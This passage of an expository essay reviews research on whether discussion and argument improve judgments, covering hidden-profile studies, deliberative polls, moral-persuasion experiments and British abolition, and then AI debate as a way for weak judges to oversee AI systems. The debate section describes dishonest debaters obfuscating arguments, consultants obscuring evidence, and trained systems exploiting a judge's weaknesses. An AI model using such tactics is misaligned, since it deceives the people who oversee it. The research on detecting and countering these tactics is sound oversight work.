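They could correct this by telling one another what they know, but several things get in the way. A fact that all three know is more likely to come up, because any of them can mention it. If each sibling has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, the chance that somebody mentions a shared fact is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, compared with 30% for a fact that only one sibling knows. On average the conversation would include 2.6 of Oakfield's four advantages and 1.8 of Elm House's six. The others can also confirm a shared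 fact when one sibling mentions it, but they have to take her word for a new one. Finally, they soon discover that they all prefer Oakfield, and may see no reason to keep talking.

In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they discussed more of their unshared facts. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) likewise conclude that the main fault in discussion is that people share too little information overall, not that they favour what everybody already knows.

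Even full disclosure may not lead a group to the best option. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that groups sometimes missed it even when nothing had gone wrong in their discussion. A sibling who already prefers Oakfield may hear that Elm House has a better nurse and discount this because the nurse might leave. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore says that a group has to be thorough and unbiased both in discussing information and in thinking about it.

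The argumentative theory can explain part of this. Given myside bias, a sibling who prefers Oakfield will seldom bring up the advantages of Elm House, and nobody will challenge her for leaving them out. But this explanation also came decades after the discovery, and shared facts would be more likely to come up even in a group with no myside bias, because more people know them. The theory does suggest a remedy, which is to make sure that somebody argues for the other home. In one experiment with hidden profiles, groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but their members also had more ill feeling toward each other.

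### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Outside the laboratory, the best-known attempts to improve public discussion are deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting, usually over a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing material, talk in moderated small groups and question experts. The researchers then repeat the survey. A citizens' assembly also brings together people chosen largely by lot, but it usually meets for longer and ends with recommendations to a government or parliament.

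These meetings are designed to avoid the failures described above. Random selection makes it likely that people will disagree, and the briefing material gives everyone a common set of facts. Mercier and Landemore report that many groups in deliberative polls did not polarise and that some moved closer together. They also cite a meeting of Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland that had beneficial effects.

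Researchers usually measure what participants know, what policies they support, and how far apart the camps are. They can mark answers right or wrong only for the first. For example, participants have learned something if more of them can say what share of the budget goes on pensions after the weekend than before. Mercier and Landemore judge the quality of the conclusions by the general opinion of observers, including experts, that they were convincing and better informed. This is useful evidence, but observers may approve of a meeting partly because it reached the conclusions they wanted.

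A shift of opinion is much harder to interpret. Suppose support for raising the retirement age goes from 40% to 55%. The same rise could occur because people understood the pension figures for the first time, or because they followed a confident speaker, a moderator's hints or the slant of a briefing paper.

Less polarization doesn't necessarily make people's views more accurate. If two equally large camps rate a policy at 2 and 8 out of 10, and both move to 5, the gap between them disappears. But if the policy deserves an 8, one camp is now three points closer to the right answer and the other is three points further away, so their average error is the same as before. Agreement may still be valuable for other reasons, such as letting people live together or pass a law.

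In some deliberative polls, researchers gave a control group the same information but no discussion, and its members changed their opinions much less or not at all. This suggests that the briefing papers alone did not cause the participants' opinions to shift. But participants may also have told one another facts, and Mercier and Landemore admit that the evidence can't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of arguments. They also acknowledge that these comparisons show that attitudes changed, not that they improved. Their argument that such changes are usually for the better depends on other results, many of them from problems with right answers.

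The result from Buenos Aires suggests a further check, which is to have several groups discuss the same policy separately. If they start from different positions and reach similar conclusions, their members are more likely to have responded to the arguments. If the groups diverge, their conclusions may depend more on who was in each group. Similar conclusions would not prove the groups right, since they might all have read the same slanted briefing.

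### When discussion helps

In nearly all of this research, discussion helps only if somebody disagrees. Mercier and Landemore suggest voting before a discussion. If everyone already agrees, the group can skip the discussion to avoid the risk of polarization, or appoint someone to defend another view.

People also need some shared interest in being right. The forecasters had one because a good team score reflected well on each member. Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2012) argue that some classic findings about group decisions look different once researchers consider that members compete as well as cooperate. For example, someone who wants her own candidate to get the job may withhold a fact that would help the group choose. In *Is Deliberative Democracy an adaptive political theory?*, Pérez Zafrilla (2016) makes this point against Mercier. He objects that if people argue largely to protect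 their reputations, they will find it safer to defend what their group already approves of than to say it is wrong. This problem matters less when a forecast will soon come true or fail than when the group's approval is the only reward.

Finally, discussion helps most when members know different things and share what they know. If everyone has the same information, the group can gain only by reasoning about it better. A group whose members keep their separate information to themselves may do no better than any one of them.

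An AI debate would meet some of these conditions better than others. It guarantees disagreement, although assigned disagreement may differ from sincere disagreement. The debaters do not share an interest in being right, so that interest has to come from the judge. The debaters might do better than the three siblings at bringing out scattered facts, because a system assigned to defend Elm House would have a reason to find all six of its advantages. But it would have no reason to mention a fact that helped neither side. If one adviser has to argue for moving the daughter's father into a care home and the other for keeping him in his own house, neither gains by proposing that he try the care home for a month.

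## Moral argument between people: experiments and history

Suppose the daughter talks to her brother before she decides about the care home. He says their father's refusal should settle the matter, and she answers that a man who forgets to turn off the gas can't make the final decision. Psychologists disagree about whether such an exchange can improve either sibling's moral judgment or only helps them articulate what they already felt.

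### Haidt and Mercier on moral reasons

The best-known case against moral reasoning starts from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the night, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, reports that most people who hear the story immediately call it wrong and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, then remember that the story rules out both. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but just know it is wrong, a response psychologists call *moral dumbfounding*.

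Haidt, a moral psychologist, concludes that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments, and that people who have to justify their judgments then argue like lawyers defending a client. He is describing how people judge, not recommending it, and he notes that following moral intuitions often has bad and sometimes disastrous results in public policy.

Mercier and Sperber accept a good deal of this, since they expect people to be as biased and lazy about moral reasons as about any others. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), describes an experiment that Melvin Snyder and his colleagues ran in the 1970s. Students had to watch an old comedy on one of two televisions. Someone was already sitting at each television, and one of these people wore heavy metal leg braces. When the televisions showed different kinds of comedy, students consistently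 preferred whichever film let them sit beside the person without braces. When both showed the same film, students had no such excuse, and they avoided the person with braces much less often. So needing an excuse can also restrain people, because sometimes they don't find one.

The disagreement is about how other people's reasons affect a listener. In Haidt's model, they can change her judgment, but by triggering a new intuition rather than by proving anything. The brother might describe their father waking in a strange room and asking for his late wife, and the daughter might feel pity that she had managed not to feel until then. She could also have come to feel it alone, by imagining herself in her father's place. Haidt thinks such persuasion is rare, and least likely when both sides begin with strong opposing feelings, as they do about abortion.

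Mercier regards his own view as a refinement of Haidt's, as Pérez Zafrilla points out. Mercier adds that people evaluate the reasons they hear, so a group that argues about a moral question could converge on a better answer. He also thinks that arguments ultimately rest on intuitions, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. They differ on whether the quality of the argument matters. Haidt's account explains the daughter's change of mind well enough if a sentimental photograph would move her as much as a good reason does. But if good reasons move her more than equally touching bad ones, she is evaluating the reasons, as Mercier says listeners do.

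The Julie and Mark experiment does not settle this. Mercier and Sperber argue that people who lost every exchange with the experimenter may have kept their opinion because they had a sensible intuition they couldn't put into words, or because they trusted that somebody better informed could answer for them. Similarly, a man who accepts climate change on the word of scientists doesn't stop believing in it because a friend makes a point he can't rebut on the spot.

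Other psychologists question whether people are dumbfounded at all. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many participants did not believe the story's claim that the sex would be harmless. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, likewise argue that people have reasons for their condemnation. For example, someone can think that Julie and Mark were wrong to risk harm even though none resulted, just as a drunk driver is wrong to risk other people's lives even if he gets home safely.

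### What "better" could mean

Anyone who claims that argument improves moral judgments needs a standard of improvement. Mercier and Sperber admit the difficulty, and remark that if there were a clear moral benchmark, people would have no reason to argue. Pérez Zafrilla reads Mercier's 2011 work as tying moral objectivity to a group's shared opinion of a person, and he criticises this standard. By that standard, a man who condemned the slave trade in Liverpool in 1770 would have been mistaken until his neighbours agreed with him.

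Researchers can measure other things that most people would want from a moral judgment, whatever they think the right answer is. One is that good arguments should move people more than bad ones. To test this, somebody has to decide beforehand which arguments are good, usually the researchers themselves or people they ask to rate the arguments.

Another is consistency, or judging similar cases alike, as when the daughter compares her father's refusal with her own. But consistency doesn't guarantee a good judgment, because she could also become consistent by deciding that nobody's refusal matters.

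Factual accuracy is the easiest to score, since there are often records to check. But the daughter could know all the facts and still care too little about what her father wants.

A judgment should also be fairly stable, at least until the person learns something new, and she should still endorse it later. If the daughter looked back in a year and thought she had weighed things properly, that would count in favour of her decision. But people also grow comfortable with their past choices and find reasons for them, so her later endorsement may only be the result of justifying the decision to herself.

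No measure of this kind is morally neutral. Rini and Bruni argue in *Archimedes in the lab* that cognitive science can't settle moral disputes by picking out the good reasoners, because every attempt assumes either a controversial moral view or a disputed view of rationality. For example, the daughter might respect a healthy man's refusal but not her father's. A researcher who marks her down for inconsistency has assumed that dementia makes no moral difference. The measures are still useful, but mainly for detecting bad judgments. If people's answers depend on irrelevant details, something is wrong with their judgment, whichever answer is right.

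Moral judgments are less stable than one might expect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which somebody could cause one death to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. The second time, 49% of the ratings were different, and 14% had crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate of reversal ranged from 8% for a dilemma about a transplant to 20% for one about gas. When the researchers later looked into the causes, most of the changes did not seem to come from participants thinking of a reason.

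People sometimes reverse a moral judgment without hearing an argument, so an experiment on moral persuasion needs a comparison group that hears none. Suppose 24 out of 100 people reverse their judgment in the week after hearing an argument. If 14 would have done so anyway, the argument accounts for only 10. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* included such a comparison group. It tested brief arguments on nine issues, including hate speech, same-sex marriage and military spending, and compared each person's opinions before and after. The researchers expected small effects because one short argument seldom changes a person's moral opinion radically.

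### Strong and weak arguments

In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene published the most direct test of whether people respond to the quality of a moral argument, again using the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read the story with either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it can produce children with birth defects, so the feeling is no evidence against sex between siblings who use reliable contraception. The weak argument was, roughly, that when siblings make love there is more love in the world. Some participants gave their judgment immediately, and others first had two minutes to think.

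The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only if they had time to think. This is the result Mercier would hope for, as it suggests that people can follow a moral argument to a conclusion that disgusts them, and that they need to examine the argument before it persuades them. It is less obvious why a dry point about evolution should be more persuasive after two minutes than immediately if, as Haidt argues, reasons work by triggering feelings.

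But the result did not replicate in two experiments with Czech students, both much larger than the original, described in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022). Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made any difference. Among 717, the strong argument did very slightly better than the weak one, but extra time did not increase its advantage. This is some evidence that people are sensitive to strong arguments. Incest may also be an unusually hard case, and Mercier and Sperber suspect that argument changes most moral beliefs more easily.

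The 2012 paper also reported that people gave more weight to consequences in moral dilemmas just after taking Frederick's three-question test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the paper's results. In one of them, people who had seen the test questions judged the dilemmas no differently from people who had not.

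In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in a series of dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or reasons for both, and chose again. Reading only opposing reasons made them more likely to switch than reading only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small. Most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they read, and that choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. They also rated the reasons for their own side as better, much as the students in the capital punishment experiment did.

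The result is discouraging about people's sensitivity to reasons, but it doesn't show that they were unreasonable. Researchers choose dilemmas because each side has serious arguments. Someone who decides not to sacrifice one person for five probably already knows that five deaths are worse than one, so reading it gives her no new reason to switch. The biased ratings are harder to excuse. Participants read the reasons on a page, so nobody could answer their objections.

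Mercier, Castelain and colleagues (2017) report three studies in *The power of moral arguments*. In one, arguments changed people's minds even about some emotionally charged moral questions. The other two examined discussion and found no consistent effect on moral judgments. If discussion helped with moral questions nearly as much as it does with the four-card problem, two studies by researchers who expected an effect would probably have found a consistent one.

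### Groups that discuss moral questions

Some experiments find that discussion changes moral judgments. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had groups of four or five judge dilemmas in which somebody breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number of people. Members first judged each case privately, then discussed it and gave a joint answer, and finally judged it privately again. The groups were more willing to accept breaking the rule than their members were individually, and more willing than combining the members' private answers would predict, so the discussion itself had an effect.

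People who think that only consequences matter will say that the groups improved, while people who think that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve will say that the groups got worse. Philosophers have disputed this question for centuries. The experiment is more informative about how stable the group judgments were. When members judged alone again, they were less willing to accept breaking the rule than their group had been.

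Keshmirian and her colleagues suspected that being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of something unpleasant. In a second experiment, held online, they also measured anxiety, which fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterwards. If lower stress explains the result, the groups may have changed their answers without anyone making a better argument. A family deciding together about the father might feel less guilty than the daughter would alone, and so might choose the care home more readily.

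Joaquin Navajas and his colleagues, who ran the estimation experiment in Buenos Aires, asked in 2019 how people with opposed moral views come to agree. Live audiences in two countries, 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another, rated how acceptable they found a controversial action in several moral scenarios. They then tried to agree on a rating in groups of three. The groups that succeeded often included people with extreme views and low confidence, along with one person who held a moderate view with high confidence. This confident moderate had the most influence on the joint rating.

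If one person rates an action 1 out of 10, another rates it 9, and a third is sure it deserves a 5, they have a good chance of agreeing on something near 5. This kind of agreement doesn't meet any of the measures of a better judgment. The third person may have understood that there are reasons both for and against the action, or may just have offered a convenient compromise. On problems with demonstrable answers, an unconfident member with the right answer often persuaded more confident ones. In these moral discussions, no member could prove an answer right, and confidence had more influence.

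Mercier and Sperber partly made up for the missing benchmark by using questions on which adults agree and children do not. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children stories about two boys. John opens a door, not knowing there is a tray of cups behind it, and breaks six. David climbs on a chair to take sweets while his mother is out, and breaks one cup. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen told these stories to nine-year-olds, most of whom thought John was naughtier. They then had children who disagreed discuss the stories in pairs. The pairs were five times more likely to choose David, the adult answer, than John.

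This is the clearest case in which moral argument led people to what nearly everyone would call a better judgment, and it did so against the view of most of the children. It also resembles the problems with demonstrable answers. A child who already believes that it is unfair to blame people for accidents only has to notice that John could not have seen the tray, which another child can point out. The case of the daughter and her brother has no such detail to find. The children's judgment was also measured against adult opinion, which served well enough here but would have been a poor guide in a society whose adults approved of slavery.

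### Ethics classes and professional philosophers

People in an experiment can give a moral judgment without having to act on it. To find out whether moral argument affects what people do, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is well known for his defence of animals, studied what students ate after a class on the ethics of eating meat. Their study, published in 2020, covered 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses. Half read an article in favour of vegetarianism, could watch a related video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes in a small group with a teaching assistant. The rest did the same for charitable giving.

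In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other group.

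In a follow-up, the same researchers had 730 students read and discuss the vegetarian article, and showed half of them a film with footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who saw the film and those who did not. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers had, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 30% to 23%. It stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken part. The drop may have been larger among those who saw the film.

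These are the most encouraging results for moral argument in adults, because students paid for lunch with their own money and had no reason to see their purchases as answers to the researchers. The follow-up also makes it unlikely that shocking pictures alone changed their opinions. But Schwitzgebel and his colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching caused the change. It could have been the argument, the facts about farms, the discussion, or a sense that their teachers and classmates disapproved of meat. The students also read mainly one side. The change shows that moral teaching can affect conduct outside the classroom, and it is some evidence of stability over the weeks the receipts covered, but it is an improvement only if the case against factory farming is good.

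Oktar (2023) reports research on how such changes come about in an introductory moral philosophy course. Students who took the course changed their views on moral controversies more than students in other courses. The change was associated with relying less on intuition, but not with deliberating more, which tended to make students surer of the views they already had. So reasons do change moral views, as Mercier claims, but thinking harder about one's own view mostly strengthens it, as Haidt would expect.

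Mercier and Sperber report Schwitzgebel's finding that ethics professors were no more likely than other philosophers to vote, pay their conference fees, answer students' emails or refrain from rude behaviour. If practice in moral argument improved moral judgment generally, we would expect the ethicists to do better.

Their judgments are no steadier either. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested them with two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody acts. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in Push, the only way to stop it is to shove somebody into its path. Most people find Push worse, but people who judge Push first are more likely to give the two cases the same rating, and they are harsher about Switch than people who judge Switch first. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden,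 2024) reports that in a 2012 experiment the order of the cases moved the rating of Switch by half a point on a seven-point scale.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments as much as those of other academics. The effect was just as large when philosophers had to pause and consider other versions of the case, and among those who already knew the trolley problem, claimed to be experts on it, or said their opinion had been stable before the experiment.

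The experiment shows why consistency can mislead. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell see order effects as a sign that people reason well, because someone who has condemned pushing and sees no relevant difference will feel obliged to condemn switching too. Rehren and Blunden doubt this and mention several rival explanations. But even if Kumar and Campbell are right, two equally consistent people could reach different conclusions just because they considered the cases in a different order. Someone arguing with the daughter could exploit this by choosing which comparison to raise first.

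### The abolition of the slave trade

Experiments last an hour or a few weeks, but large changes in moral opinion can take generations, so Mercier and Sperber turn to history. Their main example is Britain's abolition of the slave trade. At the end of the eighteenth century, Britain dominated the transatlantic trade and had just acquired vast new territories in the Americas where slave labour was likely to be hugely profitable, yet Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

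The case for abolition was harder to make than it looks now. Traders and planters told the public that life in Africa was so bad that captives rejoiced at leaving it, and that the ships provided them with tobacco and music. Few people in Britain could check these claims. Many Britons lived hard lives themselves, and the navy kidnapped thousands of men in British ports to serve as sailors. Defenders of the trade relied most on economic arguments. Liverpool's economy depended on slave ships, Manchester needed cotton, and pamphleteers invented a figure of seventy million pounds for the sum at stake.

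According to Mercier and Sperber, the abolitionists won the moral argument by showing Britons that they were being inconsistent. Britons were proud of their liberty and their Christianity, and the slave trade was compatible with neither. This argument was too abstract to outweigh the economic case, so the campaigner Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling around England to collect evidence about the trade. Former slaves published their life stories, and former slave traders described what they had seen.

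William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, answered his opponents' arguments directly. Slavers said no merchant would mistreat such valuable cargo. Wilberforce replied that a merchant's profit depended on how many people he could crowd into the ship and how little he fed them. Planters said the trade had to continue because slaves in the colonies had too few children to keep up their numbers. Edward Long, whose *History of Jamaica* was the planters' favourite authority, blamed the women. But he had also written that the slaves with the lightest work had the most children. Wilberforce concluded from this that planters who treated their slaves less brutally would not need to import any more.

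This is how Mercier and Sperber think argument should work. Wilberforce started from things his opponents had already said, just as the woman with the news about the footbridge started from what her neighbour believed. In 1792 three-quarters of the House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually. But the House of Lords delayed, the French Revolution and the wars with Napoleon made radical causes suspect, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 15 years later.

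The campaign also shows that people who agree on a moral question can still argue usefully. It began with a committee of twelve, most of them Quakers, who all thought slavery evil. Such a group might have ended up demanding immediate emancipation, which had no chance at the time. In their replies to critics, Mercier and Sperber suggest that the members escaped group polarization because they disagreed about means. They argued over those means and settled on the more realistic aim of ending the slave trade.

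The same chapter also discusses Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal but owned nearly two hundred slaves. In his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he argued that emancipation would end in a race war and that black people were inferior in body and mind. Mercier and Sperber present him as a brilliant man whose solitary reasoning produced excuses. But other people did argue with him. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free black astronomer, sent him a letter that quoted the Declaration of Independence back at him. The letter appealed to consistency, like the arguments that Mercier and Sperber credit with changing minds in Britain. Jefferson replied politely but kept his slaves.

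Jefferson's reply fits an argument that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made in a 2014 lecture on British abolition. Anderson holds that people with power over others tend to form moral views that suit them, and that moral argument alone rarely changes those views. Slaveholders heard the case against slavery for decades, including from fellow Christians, and found ways to answer it. In her account, those in power took the question seriously only after petitions, boycotts and resistance by enslaved people, and it took practical experience of emancipation to show that a society could manage without slaves.

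Anderson's argument is less damaging to Mercier and Sperber than it first appears, because their theory predicts that people will resist good arguments when they stand to lose by accepting them. A Jamaican planter stood to lose his fortune, a Manchester weaver perhaps a little income, and many other petitioners almost nothing. Argument could have persuaded the public, who could then have put pressure on Parliament. If so, the abolitionists won by recruiting enough other people to outvote the planters, rather than by defeating them in debate. How well argument worked then depended on how many people had little at stake.

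Kwame Anthony Appiah, another philosopher, raises a different difficulty in *The Honor Code* (2010). He points out that the main arguments against slavery were familiar long before the practice ended, so their content can't explain why it ended when it did. He thinks honour explains much of the change. Britons came to feel that the trade disgraced their country, and working people came to see slavery as an insult to labour and so to themselves.

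The evidence that Mercier and Sperber cite can support Appiah as easily as it supports them. In a 1788 sermon, James Dore said that the idea of trading in people should disgust all men, Britons more than most, and Christians above all. A listener could take this as an argument that her beliefs were inconsistent, or as a reproach to her pride in being British. The political theorist Agnes Tam combines the two, holding that the abolitionists succeeded by giving Britons reasons, as members of a nation, to change their understanding of British honour. If she is right, argument and honour worked together, and it makes little sense to ask how much each contributed on its own.

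### Why one case cannot isolate the effect of argument

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that other factors helped, from the economy to international politics. We can't measure how much argument added, because there is no otherwise identical country without Clarkson or Wilberforce to compare Britain with. The closest we can get is to compare Britain with itself over time. The abolitionists had most of their arguments in 1792, but the trade continued for another 15 years, so the arguments were not enough by themselves. We can't tell from one country's record whether Parliament would have acted without them.

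Rehren and Blunden explain that a historian would also have to show that the people who read the evidence were the one who changed their minds. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 300 read Clarkson's evidence and 300 turned against the slave trade. The evidence may have persuaded them if they were the same 300 people, but not if they were mostly different people. The town's totals would be the same in both cases, and surviving records of pamphlets and petitions mostly give totals.

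People may also have read abolitionist pamphlets because they had already turned against the slave trade, and politicians may have spoken for abolition once it had become popular. Wilberforce became an evangelical Christian before he took up the cause, and Mercier and Sperber think his conversion made him more open to the arguments. Religion could likewise have led other people both to read about slavery and to condemn it, as could education or a rise in income that left them more attention for strangers.

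Even if the pamphlets changed people's minds, they may not have done so through reasoning. A reader who learned how tightly the captain of a slave ship packed his captives might have noticed a conflict with her principles, or felt horror and pity. Rehren and Blunden mention research on contact between hostile groups, where changes in feeling seem to reduce prejudice more than new knowledge does. Haidt would add that people adopt their friends' moral views without hearing any reasons. If argument persuaded a few hundred leaders and everyone else followed them, it was important to abolition, but abolition is weak evidence of how well ordinary people judge moral arguments.

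The choice of case is also a problem, because Mercier and Sperber picked a campaign that succeeded and that nearly everyone now admires. A fair assessment of what moral argument has done would include the people persuaded by Jefferson and others like him. The chapter quotes a description of Jefferson as the intellectual godfather of the racist pseudo-science that American anthropologists later developed.

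## AI debate on questions with known answers

Most experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, such as whether a computer program works or what medical research found about masks. A vote like Parliament's to ban the slave trade has no known answer to check against, even though nearly everyone now thinks Parliament was right.

### How a weak judge could settle a long argument

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every later statement the lie requires, while her opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can see. Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a simple program that never makes a mistake on a small question.

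One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge can only add numbers and check whether one number at a time is prime. The rules require Alice to say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and Bob then chooses which half to dispute.

1. Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the three.
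2. She says there is one from 9 to 12 and there are two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
3. She says there is one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the second pair.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so at least one count is false at every step. The debate also stays short as the problem grows. Sixteen numbers take four halvings and about a trillion take forty, and the judge still tests only one number at the end.

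The general result uses the same idea. Let *H* be the judge's check on a question *q*, which equals 1 if the judge sides with Alice. If Alice is the only adviser, she wins if some statement *x* gives *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. If Bob can reply, she needs an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y*. Each further turn adds another such condition.

A fast judge with one adviser can settle problems in NP, the class where a right answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. The same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by hearing a debate whose length grows only moderately with the size of the question. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

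Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. A person may misjudge the last small step, and real debaters do not play perfectly. The judge also needs some evidence that the debaters can't falsify. In a first experiment, the researchers used pictures of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not change them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

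### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Bob beat Alice because he could count the primes in any range himself. In 2020 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could avoid losing this way, a problem researchers now call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which part is wrong.

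In some debates, lying is easier than refuting the lie. For example, a dishonest debater might support a false conclusion with a hundred technical claims, one of which is mistaken. Her opponent knows the conclusion is false, so he knows there is a mistake somewhere, but not where. If he can dispute only one claim and picks at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the judge watches him attack a sound claim and lose.

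*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One debater, the prover, still breaks the argument into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and no longer has to find the mistake. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.

If the estimator gives each of the hundred claims a probability of 99%, he expects about one to be false, which is reason enough to doubt the conclusion. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable, and she loses.

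Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A chain of a hundred independent claims that must all be true is unstable. If each claim is 99.9% likely, the chain has a 90% chance of holding, but if each is 99% likely, the chance falls to 37%. The procedure would reject such a chain even if every claim in it were true, so the prover would need a stable argument instead, perhaps one with several separate lines of support.

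The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of its authors corrected the error in a 2026 revision. A theorem about the best way to play also doesn't guarantee that AI systems will learn to play that way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied prover-estimator games in practice and found that the systems settled on strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no useful information.

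### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first experiments with judges of natural-language debates mostly used reading comprehension questions about a long story that the debaters could see and the judge could not. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 in a study with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in those consultancies came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024, and judges again did better with debate than with consultancy.

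These results may have depended more on finding evidence than on judging arguments. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence from a story the judge cannot see gives her a fact she could not have had otherwise. Google DeepMind researchers later tested debate on problems in mathematics, coding and logic that the judge could read in full. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these problems, and did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

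Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate because experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Julian Michael recalls that one AI judge believed the arguing AI in about 90% of cases. Such a judge would also score 50%, because it would accept 90% of the right answers but reject only 10% of the wrong ones. A judge can't believe both sides of a debate, so the format protects a trusting judge even if the arguments are poor.

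### People judging debates about facts

Two more recent experiments tested people on real-world claims. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after each procedure.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
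| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Little-known technologies | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 results come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics. They decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. The language model GPT-4o argued and cited sources, and judges could ask it questions in both debates and consultancies. The study had 448 of each, so each person judged several claims. The results are therefore weaker evidence about people in general than results from 896 separate judges would have been.

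Among mainstream judges, accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). Debate helped both groups about equally, with sceptics gaining 7.0 points and mainstream judges 6.9. The results differed because consultancy seems to have helped the sceptics somewhat and misled the mainstream judges, who gave up a right answer in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

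These comparisons depend heavily on the consultant arguing for the wrong answer half the time. In the detailed counts, judges were right at the end of about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer, more often than after debates, and about 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If judges kept responding the same way, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would help them more than a debate would.

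Safety researchers have good reason to test an adviser that is wrong half the time, because they want a method that works when nobody knows whether the AI system is honest. But on well-documented facts, an ordinary AI adviser may be right far more than 70% of the time. Someone looking up such a fact could find one honest answer more useful than a debate in which one side has to defend a falsehood.

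#### A larger experiment with an uneven start

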